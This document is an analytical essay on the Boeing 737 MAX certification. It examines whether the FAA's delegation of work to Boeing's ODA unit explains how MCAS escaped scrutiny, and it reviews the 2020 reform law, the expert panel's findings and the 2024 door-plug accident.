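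The fourth incident concerns the cockpit alert that should have warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing tested the software in July 2015 but did not notice until August 2017 that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator. A unit member agreed to postpone the repair until 2020 so that Boeing could combine it with the introduction of a later model, the MAX 10. Boeing prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 MAX aircraft with the fault, which affected more than 80 per cent of the fleet.

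The unit member could not plausibly say that no rule applied here. Elwell told the committee in July 2019 that safety regulations did not require the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, Boeing had to install a working one on every MAX. The member had accepted that Boeing would keep delivering aircraft that did not match their certificate. This was a serious lapse, and postponing the repair suited Boeing's schedule. But the lapse happened after certification, so it cannot explain why the FAA approved MCAS.

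Four incidents are too few to show how often the conflict distorts judgment. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the committee was looking for failures on one troubled aircraft. It did not compare the incidents with the occasions on which members had warned the FAA or refused to approve a design. People can also fail to pass on important information without any conflict of interest. The FAA's own test pilots, whose salaries the government paid, knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful and did not tell other FAA offices. The 2013 minutes are the best evidence that a conflict contributed, because they record the reason for the decision.

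### The 2016 survey

A whistleblower gave the committee the results of an internal survey in which Boeing had asked its unit members about undue pressure. Boeing had presented the results in November 2016, near the end of the MAX's certification. Of the members who responded, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The House staff described the larger figure, 39 per cent, in three ways. They wrote in one place that these members had "perceived" undue pressure, in another that they had perceived "potential" undue pressure, and in a third that they had "experienced" it. These claims differ, because a member who sees that a manager could apply pressure may never have received an improper request. The percentages also cover only the members who answered. Those with complaints may have been more willing to respond, and those who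 feared consequences less willing.

Even on the weakest reading, the survey casts doubt on the ODA's safeguards against undue pressure. The Special Committee had considered these safeguards adequate, but they rely heavily on members reporting the pressure. If three in ten respondents worried about the consequences of reporting it, the reporting channels will miss some of the worst cases. The survey does not show that pressure led any member to approve a noncompliant design, but it shows that many felt less independent than they are supposed to be under the law. The JATR later reported signs of the same problem.

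Boeing deserves some credit for asking about undue pressure. Teal and Leverkuhn told committee staff that they knew about the survey, but they dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant issue. They ran the programme whose schedule was most likely to put pressure on unit members. After the MAX's first flight in 2016, Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule. The two managers' response to the survey suggests that a company can measure undue pressure without its managers doing much about it.

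### FAA managers who overruled their specialists

The majority's charge of regulatory capture rests partly on disputes inside the FAA. Several career officials documented cases in which the agency's technical experts judged a Boeing design potentially unsafe and noncompliant, and FAA managers overruled them at Boeing's request. One case concerned the 737 MAX's rudder cables, and another the 787 Dreamliner's lightning protection. DeFazio and Larsen wrote to the FAA Administrator about both in November 2019.

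Managers are entitled to overrule specialists, who are sometimes too cautious, and neither dispute had anything to do with the MAX crashes. But the complaints resemble those that FAA engineers made to the inspector general's auditors in 2011 and 2021. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, found similar concerns when it surveyed the agency's aviation safety branch between October 2019 and February 2020. Among respondents from the Aircraft Certification Service, 56 per cent thought that external pressure, for instance from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. One employee complained that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want".

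Only 1,814 of the 7,147 people in the branch responded, about a quarter, and they did so while the FAA was under attack over the MAX, which may have made them more critical. Although 71 per cent thought that their immediate manager supported safety, the respondents mostly distrusted senior leaders. MITRE also conducted 17 interviews and 25 focus groups, and concluded that those leaders' response to industry pressure was central to the organisation's problems. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that many FAA specialists believed their leaders favoured industry, but weaker evidence that the leaders did.

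The FAA's decisions after the Lion Air crash are stronger evidence for the charge than its staff's opinions. In December 2018 the agency estimated that without a repair to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and said it lacked the data to justify grounding it. A year later Bahrami told committee staff he was not familiar with the details of that analysis. He also said he could not recall any conversation with Boeing about the MAX between the two crashes. Emails show he had agreed to a call with a senior Boeing official about Lion Air in January 2019, though it is not clear that the call took place. These facts are consistent with capture, but also with officials who were badly informed and too confident in a repair.

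The FAA had not delegated any of these decisions to Boeing. Its managers decided the disputes over the rudder cables and the lightning protection, and the agency decided whether to ground the MAX. These decisions are clearer evidence of a weak regulator than of a flaw in delegation. They are also a reason for caution about the most obvious alternative, which is for the FAA to take back all certification work from Boeing. The engineers making the findings would then answer to the same FAA managers. Boeing could no longer influence them through their pay, but it could still appeal to their superiors.

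Capture and delegation are connected, however, because FAA managers also decide what to delegate. A week after the second crash, Dominic Gates reported in the Seattle Times (reproduced by The Pulitzer Prizes) that FAA managers had pushed the agency's safety engineers in 2015 to delegate safety assessments to Boeing and approve the results quickly. A manager who wants to please a company can overrule an engineer, but can avoid that dispute by delegating the work to the company.

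Industry also helped to shape the programme. After the 2012 reauthorization act required the FAA to consult industry on its certification process, the agency set up a committee chaired jointly by Bahrami, then a regional FAA manager, and a Boeing adviser on the ODA. The initiatives that the FAA based on the committee's recommendations included expanding the ODA programme. Congress had asked for industry's involvement, so this was not improper, and Boeing's experience was useful. But when the FAA designs its oversight with the largest company it oversees, the result is likely to suit that company.

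### Inherent or badly managed?

The majority wanted to reform delegation. Its report acknowledges that aviation authorities around the world delegate in order to use manufacturers' knowledge of their own products, and it places the "fundamental flaws" in the ODA programme's "implementation and operation". The staff wanted better training for unit members, much stronger FAA oversight, a way for members to take concerns directly to the agency, and quick action against any member who served the company's interests instead of the FAA's. They added that the ten-second test "argues strongly for a disclosure requirement".

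DeFazio presented the bipartisan certification bill to the committee two weeks after the report and said that aviation safety should never be partisan (House Transportation Committee, 2020). Larsen later described the legislation as a response to "cultural and structural deficiencies" in the ODA programme and in the FAA's oversight of manufacturing (House Transportation Committee, 2021). Congress passed a reform law in December 2020 that kept delegation.

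The evidence supports the moderate remedy better than it supports the word "inherent", if that word means that the arrangement cannot work. The conflict of interest is inherent because the company pays the unit members, which training cannot change, but the damage it does depends on the safeguards. Boeing's unit members had no specific duty to report concerns, needed to go through the company before contacting the FAA, and could reasonably doubt that the agency would support them. All of this could be changed without ending delegation. The report's wording is also more cautious in places than its headline claim, since one finding is only that unit members "may be impaired" from acting independently.

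Returning to individual designees would not be enough. The committee describes three cases in which the FAA removed designees, and a court had to decide each one. In one, the agency first had concerns about an engineer in 1997 but took more than three years to refuse to renew his appointment. Another designee, who examined pilots, had given applicants the answers to their tests. The agency won all three cases, but the committee noted that removals are very rare. So although the FAA had more power over designees under the old system, using it took a long time, and the former Boeing engineer may have remembered that power as stronger than it was.

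The majority could reasonably reply that giving unit members direct access to the FAA helps only if the FAA acts on their concerns. The same report describes an FAA that overruled its experts and, as of September 2020, had failed to penalise Boeing for the inoperative alerts. If that description is accurate, direct access would have helped less than the committee hoped. Even if the unit member who worried in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation had reached an FAA engineer who shared the concern, an FAA manager might still have accepted Boeing's explanation that the system violated no requirement.

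A duty to disclose would still have made a difference. The FAA's engineers could not argue about the ten-second test or the 2016 concerns because nobody told them about either. A written warning from one of Boeing's own unit members would have been harder for a manager to dismiss than an FAA specialist's suspicion, and it would have left a record for the inspector general. The majority's strongest evidence shows that unit members knew things the FAA needed to know and that the rules let them keep quiet.

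## Whether MCAS escaped scrutiny because the work was delegated

The silence of Boeing's unit members is evidence against delegation only if government engineers in their place would have found the flaw in MCAS. That depends on who was responsible for MCAS at each stage of the approval and what the FAA knew at the time. The FAA reviewed the flight controls itself while Boeing designed MCAS and made it more powerful, and handed that review to Boeing's unit only late in the programme.

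### How MCAS changed during certification

An earlier version of MCAS flew on a military tanker that Boeing had developed from the 767. Partly for that reason, Boeing's engineers did not regard the MAX version as new or novel, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Boeing needed MCAS on the MAX because the aircraft's aerodynamics might otherwise have kept it from meeting federal rules on high-speed handling.

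Revision C of Boeing's MCAS software requirements contained values only for high speeds, as on the tanker. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall with the existing speed trim system alone, so in early 2016 Revision D added values for low speeds. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing never updated its system safety assessment beyond Revision C, because it considered high speed the critical case. It also reasoned that several false activations would be no worse than one, since the crew would retrim the aircraft after each.

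The table below combines the JATR's findings with the inspector general's June 2020 timeline, as described in The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

| Date | Decision | Who made it | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Add a high-speed MCAS to the MAX | Boeing's design team | A brief presentation with few details |
| June 2013 | Present MCAS to outsiders as part of the speed trim system | Boeing staff, with a unit member's agreement | Nothing about the plan |
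| Late 2013 | Keep about two-thirds of the certification plans, including flight controls | The FAA | Boeing's plans, which did not highlight MCAS |
| By early 2016 | Use one angle-of-attack sensor, rate the hazard and assume pilots respond within four seconds | Boeing's design team | A summary of the hazard assessment, which came too late to affect the design |
| Early 2016 | Extend MCAS to low speeds and give it more power | Boeing's design team | FAA test pilots learned of the change, but the engineers reviewing system safety did not |
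| 2016 | Revise the hazard assessment, finding that a response slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic | Boeing | Nothing |
| Between early 2016 and March 2017 | Delegate the MCAS safety documents to Boeing's unit | The FAA, on its reviewer's recommendation | A safety assessment of the earlier version |
| March 2017 | Certify the MAX 8 | The FAA, after delegating every certification plan | Still no full description of MCAS |

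Boeing sent the FAA many large documents, but few were useful for understanding MCAS. Because the MAX had an amended certificate, many were revisions of documents for the previous 737, and Boeing had spread its description of MCAS across several of them. The JATR concluded that the FAA's technical staff would not have learned from these documents how the system was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing did not update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed extension.

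Boeing gave the FAA only a summary of the hazard assessment, while the reasoning and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal "coordination sheets". Boeing submitted the summary when the FAA was about to authorise official flight tests, too late for the agency to influence the design.

The inquiries differ on whether Boeing analysed the more powerful version of MCAS. The JATR saw no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C, but the inspector general found that Boeing had revised its hazard assessment in 2016. The JATR may not have seen that revision, since export controls and the confidentiality rules of accident investigations limited its access. The Special Committee wrote that Boeing had considered a false activation across the full range of speeds and conditions in which the aircraft flies. Even if Boeing did so internally, it did not send the FAA the 2016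 revision.

### Who was responsible for the flight controls

In successive sentences, the Special Committee's report says that the FAA kept approval of the flight controls to the end, and then that the agency delegated it after years of review. The JATR found that the FAA first kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS and later delegated it.

The inspector general's figures support the JATR. According to The Columbian, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 detailed certification plans in late 2013. Three years later it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all 91. The Special Committee counted 93 plans at the start, of which the FAA kept 58. The totals don't match, perhaps because Boeing and the FAA reorganised the plans, but on either count the FAA kept nearly 60 at first. If it had delegated every plan by the time it certified the aircraft, it cannot have kept the flight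 controls to the end.

The date of the handover matters more than the final count. The FAA engineer who reviewed the system safety assessment told the inspector general that he had not known about MCAS's added power when he recommended delegating review of the system to Boeing, so he presumably made the recommendation after Boeing extended MCAS in early 2016. By then Boeing had already chosen the single sensor, assumed a four-second response and decided that the extension needed no new safety assessment, all while the FAA was responsible for reviewing the flight controls.

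The Columbian's conclusion that the FAA had enabled "virtual self-certification" goes too far for the flight controls, because an FAA engineer had read the safety assessment and FAA pilots had flown the aircraft. The FAA was formally responsible, but it did not analyse MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the Lion Air crash. Several of its certification engineers said that this was the first time anyone had given them a full picture of the system.

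### If FAA engineers had reviewed the same documents

MCAS would largely have escaped scrutiny even without delegation. If the FAA's reviewer had kept the flight controls instead of recommending that Boeing take them over, he would still have had an assessment of software that Boeing had since changed. Nothing in the assessment would have alerted him that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds. It also left out key assumptions about how pilots would react, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, which describes the inspector general's 2021 audit.

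Even without knowing about Revision D, a more demanding FAA reviewer might have objected to Boeing's probability calculation, if the FAA's copy included it. Boeing rated the failure "hazardous", the second most serious category, so its probability could be no higher than one in ten million. Boeing's assessment met this limit partly by assuming only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope, which allowed the failure itself to be as likely as one in 10,000. The JATR said that this approach was not standard in the industry, and that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from FAA guidance meant for choosing flight tests.

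He could also have insisted that Boeing describe MCAS in one document instead of several, which the JATR later recommended as a general practice. Boeing would then have had to state which sensors the system used and how far it could move the stabiliser. The FAA had the power to require this whether or not it later delegated the item. But its Boeing office was short of experienced engineers, and a reviewer who has no reason to think a system important will probably not spend weeks on it.

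Boeing's unit members had access to much more, since they could read the company's internal documents and question the designers. This familiarity with the product is a main argument for delegation. They were also responsible for the flight-control findings when the FAA certified the MAX. Boeing was about to deliver aircraft with Revision E of the software and a safety assessment that stopped at Revision C. The FAA's engineer did not know that the software had changed, but people inside Boeing did. The unit should have made sure that the assessment covered the new revision, and its failure to do so is the most direct way delegation failed on MCAS.

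It is less certain that an FAA engineer would have done better in the same role. Without access to Boeing's internal records, he would have depended on the company to tell him that Revision C was out of date, and it had not done so.

### If Boeing had told FAA engineers about the change

The JATR gave no argument for its belief that FAA involvement would have made MCAS safer, but another of its findings describes how this might have happened. The FAA and a manufacturer use "issue papers" to settle how the rules apply to an unusual feature, and must close them all before certification. Pilots normally use the stabiliser to trim an aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without constant pressure on the controls. MCAS used it to change how heavy the control column felt, a use the regulations had never addressed. The JATR thought that if the technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would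 likely have required an issue paper on this use. Their analysis would likely have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, as it did in both crashes.

This sequence is plausible, but it requires the FAA to have understood the system, pressed the question and rejected Boeing's answer. The FAA sometimes accepted Boeing's answers even on subjects it had not delegated. In an issue paper on pilot training, its staff raised the concern that the combined effect of all the changes from the previous 737 might require more than Level B training. Boeing replied that no earlier amended certificate had set a precedent for considering combined effects, and that the FAA's own guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this on 26 January 2016, although its staff had identified the same sort of problem that the JATR later criticised.

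Boeing could have defended the low-speed extension in the same way. The FAA's guidance was for manufacturers to assume that a pilot would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, and Boeing relied on this when it decided that repeated activations were no worse than one. The FAA's test pilots knew about the extension but did not tell the engineers who reviewed system safety. According to Insurance Journal, the inspector general saw this as a lack of consistent communication within the FAA and between the agency and Boeing. The pilots may not have known about the single sensor, so their silence does not show that a fully informed engineer would have accepted the design.

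The review of the redesigned MAX shows what FAA engineers can do with full information. Boeing at first focused on changing when MCAS activated and reset. The FAA reports that continued testing led it to take a broader view of how MCAS worked within the speed trim system. Boeing and the FAA then found that the flight control computer could also fail in an extremely unlikely way that only a prompt response from the pilots could have countered. Boeing changed the software so that each of the two computers could detect a false command and stop it. This hazard had not caused either crash, so the review went beyond the known defect.

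But more than 40 FAA staff worked on that review full time, about as many as the agency's whole Boeing office employed, and after two crashes they knew which system to examine. The review is good evidence that government engineers can find such faults, but much weaker evidence that they would have found this one in 2016. A full briefing would probably have changed something about MCAS, though perhaps only the manual or the training.

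If so, the benefit would have come from the information, which the FAA could have obtained without ending delegation. Its engineers could have demanded an issue paper and a second sensor, then left a unit member to check that Boeing had added the sensor. If the FAA had ended delegation but still relied on Boeing to volunteer the change to MCAS, it would not have received the briefing.

### If safety reviewers had not answered to the design team

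At Boeing, the team that designed a system also assessed its safety. The JATR could not establish whether the company had an independent group to coordinate this work. It heard that Boeing used hazard assessments to document finished designs rather than improve them, and it thought this was true of the MCAS assessments. They updated reports on the previous 737 and did not seem to have helped anyone identify new hazards.

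An independent reviewer inside Boeing could have objected to the MCAS design without any new regulation. In its instructions for safe design, Boeing told engineers to try to eliminate a hazard, or to add protective features or warnings, before relying on pilots to deal with it. The MCAS designers relied on pilots from the start. The system did not compare sensors and had no adequate limit on how far repeated commands could move the stabiliser. A reviewer who applied the instructions could have required a sensor comparison and an adequate limit, as the FAA did after the crashes.

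This reviewer would also have had the information that the FAA lacked. Boeing wrote the 2016 hazard assessment, which warned about responses slower than ten seconds, and had documented the earlier simulator test in which one of its pilots was that slow.

Unit members were already supposed to provide independent judgment, and when some of them raised the right concerns, colleagues explained those concerns away. Another group of Boeing employees under the same schedule might have met with the same response, so the JATR wanted the safety group to have the authority to influence the design as well as to comment on it. The group would also have had a different job. A unit member decides whether a design complies with a regulation, so Boeing could answer the doubts about MCAS by saying that it violated no requirement. That answer would not be enough for a safety reviewer, whose job was to ask whether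 the design was dangerous.

Of the three changes, this one would probably have done most to prevent the flaw, because people with the relevant documents would have been asked the right question. But it depends on Boeing giving the group real authority, and the company's managers had dismissed the survey in which unit members reported undue pressure. The FAA used a similar arrangement outside Boeing when it reviewed the redesign, appointing a Technical Advisory Board of experts who had played no part in the original certification, several of them from other government agencies. The FAA says that it and Boeing adopted all the board's recommendations up to August 2020. But the board had Boeing's full attention after two accidents, which an outside panel could not have counted on in 2016.

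### What foreign regulators missed

Foreign authorities also reviewed the MAX before their airlines could fly it. In this process, called validation, they usually accept much of the work of the country that first certified the aircraft and examine selected points themselves. The European and Canadian authorities both reviewed Boeing's methods for preventing design errors in the MAX and accepted the aircraft. Regulators who did not work for Boeing therefore had a chance to find the flaw, which suggests that company employees were not the only obstacle to finding it.

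European regulators came closest to scrutinizing MCAS when they recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of single and multiple failures, which traces how a fault in one system can affect others. Boeing kept the analysis as an internal document. The inspector general described what seems to be the same analysis, in which Boeing rated the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic but considered it acceptable because it was extremely unlikely.

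This shows that a foreign regulator could see a weakness in the paperwork, but that the weakness was not enough to stop the approval. Even if Boeing had handed over the analysis, it might not have exposed MCAS. The analysis considered the loss of one sensor together with a false reading from the other, and Boeing did not update it after adding MCAS, so it would not have shown what one false reading could do through the new software.

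Foreign regulators' acceptance of the 737 MAX therefore supports the view that more government reviewers, given the same documents, would probably have missed the flaw. It is little help in judging what informed reviewers would have done. It is also weaker evidence than the number of countries suggests, because authorities that rely on the FAA's findings are likely to repeat its mistakes.

Some of the JATR's members came from authorities that had accepted the MAX themselves, so they had some reason to prefer an explanation in which better work by the FAA would have prevented the problem. The panel's finding that Boeing's documents did not explain MCAS is more reliable than its opinion, because the finding rests on two weeks of reading those documents.

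### How far the standards allowed the design

The assumption that pilots would respond in four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights, which generally allowed one second to recognise a fault and three to react. Manufacturers also applied it to airline pilots. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or a little over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

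The JATR found no studies to support these times. The three-second allowance dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer times, even when the pilots expected the event. Yet manufacturers had to justify the recognition time they assumed only if it was shorter than the standard one second.

An FAA engineer would have worked from the same guidance. He could have asked for evidence, as the JATR thought the FAA should do routinely, but Boeing would have been entitled to reply that it had followed the accepted method. An advisory group had also recommended changes to modernise the system safety rules in 2001, and the FAA had still not adopted them when the JATR reported in 2019.

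The rule for changed aircraft covered only the changes and the areas they affected, which made the interaction between MCAS and its sensor easy to miss. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS did not affect them, but a faulty sensor could affect MCAS. The JATR recommended that the FAA also examine "areas affecting a change". Without such a review, a company engineer and a government engineer could both follow the rule correctly and never consider the combination that contributed to both crashes.

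### Who decided whether MCAS was new

Several of the FAA's protections, including its power to write special conditions, apply only when someone recognises that a feature is unusual. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS novel, but the JATR disagreed, citing important differences in what the MAX version did and how Boeing had built it. It thought Boeing should have drawn the FAA's attention to the system.

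How Boeing and the FAA classified MCAS affected which tests it had to pass. Boeing did not identify it as subject to the regulation on equipment that pilots use in the cockpit, so nobody designed tests of how crews would cope with it. The JATR suspected that MCAS and related functions might amount to a stall identification system. If they did, a design that a single failure could trigger by mistake would not have met the FAA's accepted guidance. That guidance might therefore have ruled out the single sensor, but only if Boeing or the FAA had decided that it applied.

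Boeing had commercial reasons to make MCAS seem ordinary, and the FAA did little to check Boeing's description of it. The inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA depended on manufacturers to point out important changes from earlier models, according to The Columbian. Boeing had not identified MCAS as one of them, so the FAA did not focus on it. The JATR found that the rules left much room for interpretation. It also found that the guidance on when a changed aircraft needs a new certificate focused on large structural changes and ignored changes to software or to the crew's role.

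Delegation explains only part of why MCAS escaped scrutiny. It let Boeing's unit take over an outdated safety assessment without correcting it, and it put company procedures between worried unit members and the FAA. It probably also left the agency's engineers with less practical knowledge of the aircraft. But Boeing made the decisive choices while the FAA was still responsible for the flight controls, and the agency missed them because it had incomplete documents, weak assumptions about pilots and no independent way to identify an important change. If the FAA had abolished Boeing's ODA in 2012 and changed nothing else, its engineers would still have received a list of 12 significant changes with MCAS under "system revisions".

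## What happened after the delegation rules were changed

The years since 2019 are a rough test of the competing explanations. Congress changed the rules on delegation, Boeing reorganised the unit whose members act for the FAA, and the FAA took some work back from the company and later returned it. If the old rules or weak supervision were to blame, pressure on unit members and serious safety lapses should have become rarer. If the fault was mainly Boeing's, both should have continued at Boeing while other companies under the same rules avoided them.

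The law, Boeing's management and the FAA's practices all changed within a few years, so it is hard to tell which change had which effect. Most of the later evidence also concerns whether aircraft were built to the approved design, whereas MCAS was a flaw in the design itself. This evidence can show whether Boeing's managers respect unit members' independence and whether the FAA supervises the company well, but it reveals little about whether the FAA would now notice another design flaw like MCAS.

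### What Congress changed

The main reform was the U.S. Congress's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which became law on 27 December 2020. It kept delegation but reversed several choices the FAA had made when it created the ODA. Since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve every new unit member at a company that designs aircraft, engines, propellers or equipment. It has 30 days to decide on each application and can withdraw its approval at any time. Congress also told the FAA to check the qualifications of existing members at companies that make airliners.

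The Act gives unit members at the makers of large airliners and their engines an FAA adviser, who keeps in touch with them and monitors their work. Individual designees had always had one. Neither the company nor the FAA may now forbid a unit member to contact the agency's staff, so Boeing can no longer enforce the restrictions that the JATR criticised. Congress also deleted its 2018 instruction to "delegate fully" to ODA holders the functions listed in their manuals, according to the statutory notes on the legal reference site CustomsMobile.

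A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes with a unit member's work now breaks federal law and can be fined personally. The Act defines interference as "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as threats or harassment, or as giving members other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. Members must report interference to an office in their own company, which investigates and sends the results to the FAA, but they can also contact the FAA directly.

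Other provisions apply to the FAA itself. Congress authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep engineers, inspectors and other experts. FAA employees who work on certification can now appeal a decision they think is wrong. Senior officials must give written reasons for the outcome and disclose any private conversation they have with the manufacturer during the appeal. This responds to the complaint that managers sided with Boeing after hearing from the company, although manufacturers can also use the appeals process to challenge the FAA's engineers.

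### How the Act would have applied to MCAS

Congress evidently wrote the disclosure rules with MCAS in mind. A manufacturer must now give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that changes an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. It must also submit a safety assessment of the system and report any later design change that would materially alter what it has submitted. Under these rules, Boeing would have had to tell the FAA that it had extended MCAS to low speeds. The manuals must also describe such a system and explain what pilots should do if it fails.

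Boeing would also have had less room to play down MCAS at the start of the project. The Act directed the FAA to require anyone applying to amend an airliner's certificate to list all new and changed systems in one document. The agency must also check at several stages of certification whether a changing system has become novel or unusual.

If a feature's failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA may not delegate the finding of compliance or the review of the safety assessment until it has "reviewed and validated" the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. Boeing rated an MCAS failure as hazardous, so under this rule the FAA would have had to examine the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds before delegating the work to Boeing's unit.

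These are good remedies for the failure that let MCAS through. But the rules still depend on the manufacturer to recognise and report a hazard, and the FAA may delegate the work once it has checked the assumptions. It can also exempt any task it considers routine. A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, far less than simulator training for the MAX could have cost Boeing. The penalty for individuals may be more effective. The FAA must revoke the airline pilot certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters for a manufacturer, which would give a technical pilot a strong reason to tell the truth.

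The Act also requires the FAA to convene a team of specialists, including experts in human factors and flight controls, when a company applies for a type certificate for an airliner. The team advises the agency on what to retain rather than delegate. Unlike the sections on disclosure and delegation, this one does not mention amended certificates, so the team might not review a project like the MAX.

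### Safety management systems

Congress also ordered the FAA to require manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, as airlines already had to. Under the Act, each system must include a confidential channel for employees to report hazards, and the company must send the FAA a summary of the reports at least twice a year. The system must also let pilots and airlines tell the manufacturer when a design assumption turns out to be wrong.

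In April 2020, the FAA said it was starting work on a rule to require safety management systems at aircraft manufacturers. Congress later called for a final rule by about January 2023, but the agency only published its proposal that month and extended the requirement to manufacturers in 2024.

Boeing had known for years that a rule requiring safety management systems was likely. When the FAA first asked for comments in 2009, the company supported the principle but wanted adoption to be voluntary, and it expected little benefit to its own safety and compliance. In a 2015 settlement with the FAA, the company promised to introduce a system, and the agency accepted the one at Boeing's commercial aircraft business in 2020.

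Boeing's safety management system had been approved for more than three years when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in January 2024, in the most serious MAX accident since the crashes. The new rule may help manufacturers that had no such system, but Boeing's experience suggests that formal approval alone does not achieve much.

### The expert panel's findings on Boeing

The Act required the FAA to appoint an expert panel within 30 days to review companies that hold an ODA to design and produce airliners. The panel first met in March 2023, more than two years late. Its February 2024 report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, is the most thorough published review of Boeing's unit since the reforms. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, examined seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews with Boeing and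 FAA employees.

The law provided for a panel of 24 members, with places reserved for NASA, the FAA, airlines, other ODA holders, independent experts and unions representing pilots, Boeing workers and FAA staff. At least 18 members had to endorse a recommendation before the panel could include it. The panel's 53 recommendations therefore needed broad support, which the JATR's did not.

In 2021 Boeing separated the management of its ODA from its design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to give unit members independent advice. The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who loses work in a furlough. Some members said that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers treated them differently or changed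 their assignments when they had not requested it.

The Act's ban on interference would not cover much of this, because a poor pay rise or a dull assignment is rarely "blatant or egregious" and a manager can usually give another reason for it. The FAA's older regulation against interference is broader but also harder to enforce without a witness or a written order.

The reorganisation was also incomplete. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the previous structure. A unit member's ordinary supervisor, who influenced the member's salary and career, also took part in the annual audit of the member's work for the FAA. Boeing could not give the panel any measurements showing whether its reforms were working, and the panel concluded that the company was not monitoring them.

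The panel found similar weaknesses in Boeing's wider safety system. Many employees did not understand the system or the ways to report a concern, and some doubted that the company's anonymous channel was really anonymous. Employees preferred to tell their managers, but the panel could not confirm that managers recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. Managers could also end up investigating reports from within their own chain of command.

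Boeing also gave executives only a modest financial reason to care about these problems. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of the company's annual bonus award for 2022. In August 2023, Boeing changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation", while the FAA was proposing that every manufacturer adopt a code of ethics naming safety as its highest priority. The wording matters less than the bonuses, because a company can call safety its top priority and still reward managers mainly for other things.

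The interviews may have understated the difficulties. Boeing's lawyers briefed some employees beforehand, and some panel members thought that staff treated the review as an audit rather than a chance to collaborate. But people with grievances may have been more eager to talk about pressure. The panel did not estimate how many unit members had experienced retaliation, so its report shows that the risk remained but not whether retaliation was more or less common than in Boeing's 2016 survey.

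Some of the fault lay with the FAA. Its staff described cases in which the agency's managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting either. The panel did not date these cases, so some may have happened before the Act. It also heard that FAA staff were asking unit members for information about Boeing unrelated to the members' delegated work, and it told the agency to stop.

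That advice is in some tension with the House majority's complaint that unit members had not told the FAA enough about MCAS. A unit member who reported everything the company did would become something like a government informant, and colleagues might stop confiding in them. The Act avoids some of this difficulty by making the manufacturer, rather than the unit member, responsible for disclosing dangerous features. But if the manufacturer breaks that duty, a unit member may still be the only person who can tell the FAA.

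By September 2024 the FAA had agreed with all 53 of the review panel's recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The U.S. Congress had given the FAA explicit power to limit, suspend or end an ODA after reading the panel's findings. Instead, the agency renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025, having also renewed it in 2022.

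### The door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, minutes after take-off from Portland. Nobody died. The aircraft had left the factory without four bolts that hold the plug in place, according to Aviación al Día's *FAA Proposes $3.1 Million Fine Against Boeing for Safety Violations* (2025). The design called for the bolts, so this was a manufacturing failure, whereas MCAS worked as Boeing had designed it.

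In June 2025, the NTSB concluded that shortcomings in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight had contributed to the accident, as did ineffective inspections and audits by the FAA, according to Mexico Business News' *Boeing Faces US$3 Million FAA Fine for Safety Issues*.

Delegating the final certificate cannot have been the cause. From November 2019 the FAA itself issued the airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX, so one of its inspectors must have approved this nearly new aircraft for flight. An inspector at the end of the production line probably could not have seen that the bolts were missing, because the cabin's interior panels covered the place where they belonged. The FAA could have caught the problem only by checking work or records earlier in production, as its audits were supposed to do.

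The accident is strong evidence that the government cannot make aircraft safe just by taking back final approval. It also suggests that new managers were not enough to reform Boeing.

The FAA responded by capping 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. By July 2026 it had raised the cap to 47 (Werner 2026, *FAA Says Boeing Can Decide Whether Or Not Its Planes Are Safe*). A production cap reduces the incentive to hurry more directly than a fine does, because a manufacturer gains less from rushing when it cannot deliver more aircraft.

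### Pressure on unit members before and after the law

The FAA has twice proposed fines against Boeing for pressure on unit members, once before the Act and once after it. In August 2020 the FAA (2020) proposed penalties totaling $1.25 million. It alleged that managers at Boeing's South Carolina plant had put undue pressure on unit members or interfered with them between September 2018 and May 2019. It alleged another case in February 2020, during an inspection of a 787-9. It also found that employees in two ODA units had reported to managers who did not hold approved ODA positions.

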